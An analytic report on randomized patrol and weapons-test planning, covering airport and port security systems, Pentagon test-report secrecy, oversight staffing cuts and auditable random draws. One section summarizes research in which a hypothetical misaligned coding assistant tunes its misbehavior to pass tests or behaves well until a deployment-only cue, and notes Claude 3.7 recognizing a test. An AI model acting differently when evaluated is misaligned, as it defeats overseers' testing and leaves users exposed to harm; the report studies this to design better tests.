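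No people took part, so the result describes only the formula, not how common moderately confused attackers are. The paper's summary gives improvements of 46 to 175 percent from planning for quantal response, but in the detailed results for one 16-machine network, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. Rahman and colleagues also tried a fixed plan against 18 simulated attackers, some of which did not follow the quantal formula. It beat the standard Stackelberg plan against 12, roughly tied with it against two, and did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the other four, which mostly or always took a single best option.

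### Checkpoints and air marshals

ARMOR has scheduled security at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007, according to Pita and colleagues. It randomizes where police set up checkpoints and which terminals the dog teams patrol. The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related system, IRIS, in October 2009 to decide which flights carry marshals. Both systems assume that the attacker is perfectly rational, which worked badly against people in most of the laboratory games.

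These dates show that two agencies trusted the method enough to use it, but not that it prevented an attack. Hijackings and airport bombings are so rare that a year without one is likely under almost any schedule. A count of weapons found at checkpoints would be easier to collect but hard to interpret, since a better schedule might lead officers to more weapons or persuade people to leave them at home. The eight-gate game copies the airport's layout, but its results come from students, online workers and a few intelligence experts, so they are still laboratory evidence.

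### Patrol boats in Boston

PROTECT randomizes which parts of a port a Coast Guard boat visits, in what order, what the crew does there and when the patrol starts. It grew out of ARMOR, and the planners chose Boston for the first trial partly because of its simple, confined geography, according to Defense Media Network. Unlike ARMOR and IRIS, it assumes that attackers follow a quantal response model. Coast Guard experts ruled out both a random attacker and a perfectly rational one, and the developers chose λ = 1.5 from the remaining range. In simulations, the resulting plan did better than the perfect-rationality plan against attackers throughout that range. This was expected because the simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula that the plan was built for.

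Of the three kinds of evidence from the port, the strongest concerns the patrol schedules. Before PROTECT, boats went out much less often on one day of the week than on the others, and sometimes visited valuable sites less often than minor ones. Afterward, patrols no longer dropped on that day, and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. The U.S. Coast Guard made the same claim in a statement that a web archive captured in October 2012. Both accounts come from organizations that built or used the system, but counting patrols requires little judgment.

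The second kind of evidence was expert opinion. A team set up by the Coast Guard to look at the port as a terrorist would judged that the patrols deterred attackers more after PROTECT than before. The team members were well informed, but they were estimating what attackers would think, and they worked for the agency whose patrols they were assessing.

The closest evidence of an outcome was a rise in documented reports of illicit activity. Crews had made none before PROTECT and made some afterward, with no increase in boats or money. The cause is hard to determine. Crews were also getting better guidance from the mock attackers, the planners had redrawn the patrol areas, and the complete absence of earlier reports suggests that crews may not have been recording such activity. Even if PROTECT was responsible, finding more smuggling or trespassing would not show that it deterred terrorists.

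At the time of the archived statement, the U.S. Coast Guard was still using PROTECT in Boston and testing it in New York and Los Angeles before a planned national release. None of the field evidence in this section is from 2025 or 2026, so it does not show whether the agencies still use these systems or how well they work now.

### Fare evaders and poachers

Researchers came closer to measuring outcomes in settings where offenses are common. On the Los Angeles Metro, they worked with the sheriff's department to randomize which trains and stations deputies checked for unpaid fares. In trials, deputies caught more people when they followed game-based schedules than when they followed uniformly random ones. Both kinds of schedule were random, so the trials isolated the effect of the choice of probabilities, which a comparison with a fixed timetable would not have done. But a patrol can catch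 more people by going where there are more passengers, so the higher count does not show that fare evaders had been watching the deputies, or that fewer people evaded fares afterward.

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans varied routes for rangers looking for poachers and their snares. Its developers and their conservation partners tested it in the field. Some tests compared its routes with earlier patrols by counting signs of human activity along the way. In others, rangers visited areas that a computer model had rated as having a high or low risk of poaching, and found more poaching in the high-risk areas. Those later tests are good evidence that the model can predict where poachers go. They don't show that randomizing helped, because a ranger following a fixed route through the same areas would have found the same snares.

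### From patrols to trials

The field systems with the most measurable results are also the least like a weapons test. Nguyen and colleagues gave fare evasion and forest protection as examples of areas that might supply enough data to fit a model of the opponent. A weapon program may never face the same opponent twice, and it might learn only in a war which weakness an enemy has chosen to exploit. Borrowing λ from another setting would be risky, since Pita and colleagues' fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39 across 15 structures with the same eight gates and the same kind of player.

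An enemy's analysts would also have longer to think than online workers paid a cent a point. The intelligence experts' results suggest that these analysts would still make mistakes, but fewer. The tester needs to plan for such mistakes mainly when the follower is a developer, because an enemy's mistakes tend to reduce the tester's loss in a contest close to zero-sum.

A patrol can succeed without finding anything if the sight of it deters an attacker. A trial can also deter a saboteur or a careless developer, but with a neutral failure there is nobody to deter, so the trial is useful only for what it reveals. The benefit of a trial can last longer, though, because a fault that engineers repair afterward usually stays repaired, whereas a patrol boat protects a pier only while it is there.

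Boston scheduled patrols every day, so a few weeks of records were enough to show that the quiet day had gone. A test campaign's five trials would be consistent with almost any set of probabilities, so an agency would need to combine records from many campaigns to check whether it was following its own plan. Even before adopting a randomized plan, the agency could search those records for predictable habits without knowing anything about its opponents. Human planners in Boston had fallen into habits that an observer could exploit, and test planners may have some too, such as favoring clear days or the nearest range.

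Testers could also measure the total harm from the faults that a test plan misses. A testing agency could prepare copies of the weapon's software, each with one known fault from a large set, and have teams of engineers choose which fault to leave in. Some teams would see a fixed list of trials and others the coverages of a randomized plan. The agency would then run the trials and add up the harm from the faults they missed. Patrol agencies can rarely do this because they don't know how many fare evaders or snares there are, whereas the testers would know the number of faults from the start.

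## What defense testing reveals to adversaries and developers

A randomized plan protects the tester only if the follower does not learn the selected trials in time to exploit that knowledge. The tester also needs the money and staff to run them. American defense testing since 2025 provides some evidence on both conditions, but none comes from a program known to have randomized its tests.

### Twenty-five years of test reports

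On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its operational test office. The reports cover major weapon programs and often describe problems with effectiveness and maintenance. The department argued that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026). Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the department issues to military and government personnel and some contractors.

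In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged the department to restore the reports. They pointed out that the reports were all already unclassified, and that the law requires the testing office to give Congress a version with no distribution restrictions. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, cites a second law that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. Officials had also briefly removed the reports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organizations. Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* reports that Warren had earlier objected when the department under Lloyd Austin cut detail from the public version.

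The withdrawal probably does little to protect reports the office had already published. Adversaries had years to copy them, and on August 17 POGO found that the files were still on the department's website, although the links to them were gone. POGO has since archived copies. The restriction could matter more for future reports, but it does not hide the office's testing habits from contractors with a card, so it offers little protection against a developer who wants to predict the next test.

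### What an enemy can use

The Pentagon's argument is stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

| Information | Value to an enemy |
|---|---|
| Probabilities set before the draw | None, if the game is zero-sum and the tester uses the best plan |
| Scenarios actually run | High, because the enemy can rely on a weakness in an untested one |
| Faults found but not repaired | High, because the enemy knows that the weapon has them |

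In the five-scenario example, the tester could publish its probabilities and still limit the expected loss to 3.12, but publishing the result of the draw raised the loss to 8.03. The allocation game assumes that engineers repair whatever a trial reveals, so it leaves out unrepaired faults. The Pentagon's worry is still reasonable, because the annual reports are largely about such faults.

Public reports can also put pressure on the department to make repairs. Suppose that under secrecy, engineers repair half of all known faults, and the enemy has an even chance of discovering each remaining fault on its own. The enemy can then exploit a quarter of the known faults. If the reports are public, the enemy knows about every remaining fault, so publication is safer only if it raises the share of repaired faults above three quarters. Whether publication is safer therefore depends on how much it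 speeds up repairs and how much the enemy could find out without it, both of which are hard to measure.

Secrecy also weakens public oversight. The withdrawn reports and a yearly assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, were the public's main unclassified sources on major weapon programs. Earlier in 2026, officials also blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, according to The Straits Times. Without such reports, outsiders are less likely to notice that a test agency has dropped its difficult trials. A developer who thinks nobody would notice has less reason to believe the agency's commitment.

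A test agency could reduce this conflict by publishing its testing probabilities, the number of trials and the number of failures, while showing the list of scenarios only to auditors with security clearances. An enemy that already knew where the weapon was weak could still learn something from the number of failures. The public would learn less from it than from the old reports, because readers could not see which problems remained.

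### Fewer people to oversee tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to reduce its staff and drop work that he considered redundant or not required by law. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. Cyber assessment then had nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, while land warfare had five, down from 19.

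The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programs for every authorized post, up from 2.1. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload because the posts include administrative staff.

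These numbers show how many people are available to check that a test plan is adequate and that testers follow it. They do not measure the test budget B in the allocation game, because the office oversees tests and does not pay for every trial. The cuts also interrupted access to past results. GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's use of test data for about two months. A tester needs such data to estimate the losses in the game and to learn where neutral failures usually occur.

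Uneven oversight may also give the military services a choice like the follower's. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a faster route for developing and fielding weapons. By February 2026, the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to the same audit (Military Times, 2026). Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Randomizing the scenarios within each overseen program would not prevent this, because a service would be responding to which programs are overseen.

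The staff said this was possible. They also thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but the audit identified no such weapon. The figures for posts and programs come from official records, but the harm was predicted by people whose own office had been cut.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on September 30, 2026, to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command that would unite the services' scattered drone programs under a four-star officer. In an October letter, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk. The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

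Each of these sources of evidence would give followers different information. Companies can prepare for a competition if they know its events, so the organizers could choose some events at random after the companies submit their systems. Combat shows how a real enemy responds, but the weapon's users suffer the harm when a weakness is exposed. It also reveals only the weaknesses that this enemy found and chose to use.

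*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command should begin limited operations by October 1, 2027. The milestones it lists cover a commander, career fields and legal powers, but not testing. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubtful support in Congress for including the command in the annual defense bill.

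DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Senate proposal would have given a similar command special authority over testing. The policy-tracking service PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarizes the bill as making the commander the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. If that summary is accurate, an officer under pressure to field drones quickly would also be in charge of testing them. That officer could be tempted to cancel a slow or expensive trial after the draw, so independent checks on the commitment would matter more.

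### Products built to pass a known test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a product built to a known test protocol. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* recounts that the cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and temporarily switch to a low-emission mode. Volkswagen, the follower in this case, therefore did not need to reduce emissions on the road.

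Randomizing tests helps against this kind of software only if it changes a cue the software uses to recognize a test. Choosing at random among laboratory procedures would not be enough if the software could recognize the laboratory. A weapons tester would have the same problem if every scenario took place on the same range, so some trials would need to look like ordinary use.

In another example from the paper, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update, with a built-in delay of several months to make detection less likely. If a weapon receives updates, a tester could hold back some trials and run them on random dates during its years of service.

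A comparable case is harder to find in weapons testing. Warren and Norcross cite the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York air-defense gun, which failed tests, as scandals that led Congress to create the test office in 1983. Their letter describes poor testing but gives no evidence that the developers had tuned either weapon to a predictable test. The Marines who fooled DARPA's sensor exploited a related problem, the narrowness of its training. The concern about weapon developers therefore rests mainly on their incentives and on cases from other industries.

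### Components that react to testing

A component can behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to cheat. In one experiment described in the same paper, researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from copying themselves too fast, so they checked the copying rate in particular test periods. Because selection favored whatever passed the check, the organisms evolved to copy slowly in those periods and fast at all other times. A weapon's learning component could similarly come to rely on some feature of the test range if engineers kept choosing the version that performed best there.

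*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* also applies the evaluation game described earlier to a company that runs an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in a fixed 1 percent of cases, it has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. But if it cannot tell tests from real use and chooses its rate of misbehavior to gain as much as possible, it misbehaves about once in 1,000 cases. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing and, if it passes, writes insecure code about ten times in real use.

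The result changes if real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that no test includes. If the assistant sees such a sign in 1 percent of real cases, its best choice is to behave well until it sees one. It will pass any number of tests and still write insecure code about 100 times in real use. For a weapon, the sign might be a type of enemy radar that no test range can reproduce. More trials, or randomizing the available ones, would not expose a flaw that only that radar triggers. The tester would have to put the sign into some trials or find the flaw by examining the software.

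This calculation describes a model, and the direct evidence about real AI systems comes from language models. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognized during a task that it was being tested. Such examples, from 2025 and before, show that some language models could recognize tests. They do not establish how often later models change their behavior as a result, or that a weapon's components do the same. An image classifier that looks for tanks lacks a language model's ability to read instructions and reason about why it received them, but it may still respond to features found only on a test range, as the digital organisms responded to the test periods.

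Language-model agents are moving into military command. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and examined the assumptions each makes about the system under test. An agent that keeps a memory, for instance, will have changed somewhat a week later, even if nobody has declared a change. They recommend narrower claims about what tests have shown, monitoring after deployment, and setting conditions under which test results expire. Their review concerns the limits of test methods and does not measure whether any system behaves differently under test.

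Monitoring may be difficult to arrange. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes a GAO survey of officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, in which three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain their uncertainty.

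### A commitment that others can check

A tester who publishes the probabilities for choosing tests can still ignore the random draw. The following procedure, which combines the allocation game with a standard cryptographic method, would make that harder. It has no known use in weapons testing.

1. Testers and range safety officers approve a library of scenarios and the combinations that can run in one campaign. They record every scenario they reject and the reason.
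2. The agency calculates the probability of each permitted list, gives the figures to an auditor and sets aside the money for the trials.
3. The developer hands over the weapon and a fixed version of its software.
4. The agency draws a list by a method that the auditor can verify.
5. The testers run the list and record every result, cancellation and substitution.

The draw for the five-scenario plan described earlier could use the numbers from 00 to 99, with each of the four possible pairs of scenarios assigned numbers in proportion to its probability.

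| Number drawn | Scenarios run |
|---|---|
| 00–29 | 1 and 2 |
| 30–68 | 1 and 3 |
| 69–77 | 2 and 3 |
| 78–99 | 2 and 4 |

The agency picks a secret number, say 47, and leaves it with the auditor in a sealed envelope. An independent source, such as a public lottery, then produces another number, say 85. The agency adds the two and keeps the last two digits. Here the total is 132, so the result is 32 and the agency runs scenarios 1 and 3. The agency cannot control the result because it chose its number before the lottery, and outsiders cannot work out the result from the lottery number because they do not know what is in the envelope.

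A digital version would replace the envelope with a *hash*, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The agency would combine its number with a long random string and publish the hash of the result. Without the string, an outsider could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched. After the campaign, the agency would show the number and the string to the auditor, who could recompute the hash and repeat the addition. The agency would have to keep both secret from an enemy for as long as the list of scenarios mattered.

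This check works even for a single campaign, as long as the auditor registers the campaign before the draw. Otherwise, an agency that disliked the result could call the draw a rehearsal and repeat it.

Even with a valid draw, an agency could bias the tests by leaving out of the library every scenario in which it expected the weapon to fail. The auditor therefore needs the list of rejected scenarios and enough expertise to question it. The test office could take on this role, but with 45 posts it might be able to audit only some campaigns.

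### Range costs, safety reviews and competing vendors

Randomizing can be expensive if the range has to prepare scenarios that it may not run. The five-scenario plan runs two trials but may need any of four scenarios. The table compares its cost with that of two fixed lists when the range prepares all four in advance. In one case, preparation costs 10 units per scenario and each trial costs 1. In the other, preparation costs 1 unit per scenario and each trial costs 10.

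| Plan | Cost if preparation is expensive | Cost if trials are expensive | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run scenarios 1 and 2 | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| Randomized plan | 42 | 24 | 3.12 |
| Run scenarios 1 to 4 | 44 | 44 | 2 |

If preparation is the main expense, the range should run all four scenarios once it has prepared them, because this costs only 2 units more than the randomized plan. The randomized plan makes more sense if trials destroy costly targets or weapons. The range could also draw the list first and prepare only two scenarios, which would cost 22 units in either case. More people would then know the list for longer, so the agency would need to freeze the developer's design before the draw and limit who sees the result.

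Safety officers must be able to stop a dangerous trial, but cancellations can reduce coverage. If they cancel half of the trials drawn for scenario 1 and nobody replaces those trials, the scenario's coverage falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The guaranteed loss rises to 6.56, which is worse than always running scenarios 1 and 2. Reviewing every scenario before the draw would prevent many late cancellations. For the rest, the agency could set a rule in advance, such as running the same scenario later, when conditions are safe. If a trial can't be postponed, the agency should recalculate the guaranteed loss using the actual coverage.

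Vendors may object that a random draw can give a competitor an easier test. This is a good objection if each company gets its own draw. Suppose two companies submit identical weapons that fail only in scenario 1. With separate draws, there is a 43 percent chance that the trials expose the fault in one weapon and miss it in the other. A single draw for both companies prevents this, provided that neither learns the drawn scenarios before handing over its weapon.

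A shared draw can still favor one company when the weapons have different faults. If one weapon fails only in scenario 1 and the other only in scenario 2, the two trials expose exactly one of the faults 70 percent of the time. An agency could reduce the role of luck by comparing the companies on a balanced set of fixed trials. It could then use random trials to look for faults that the winner must repair before the military accepts its weapon. The companies could prepare for the fixed trials, but the winner would still have to pass trials it could not predict.
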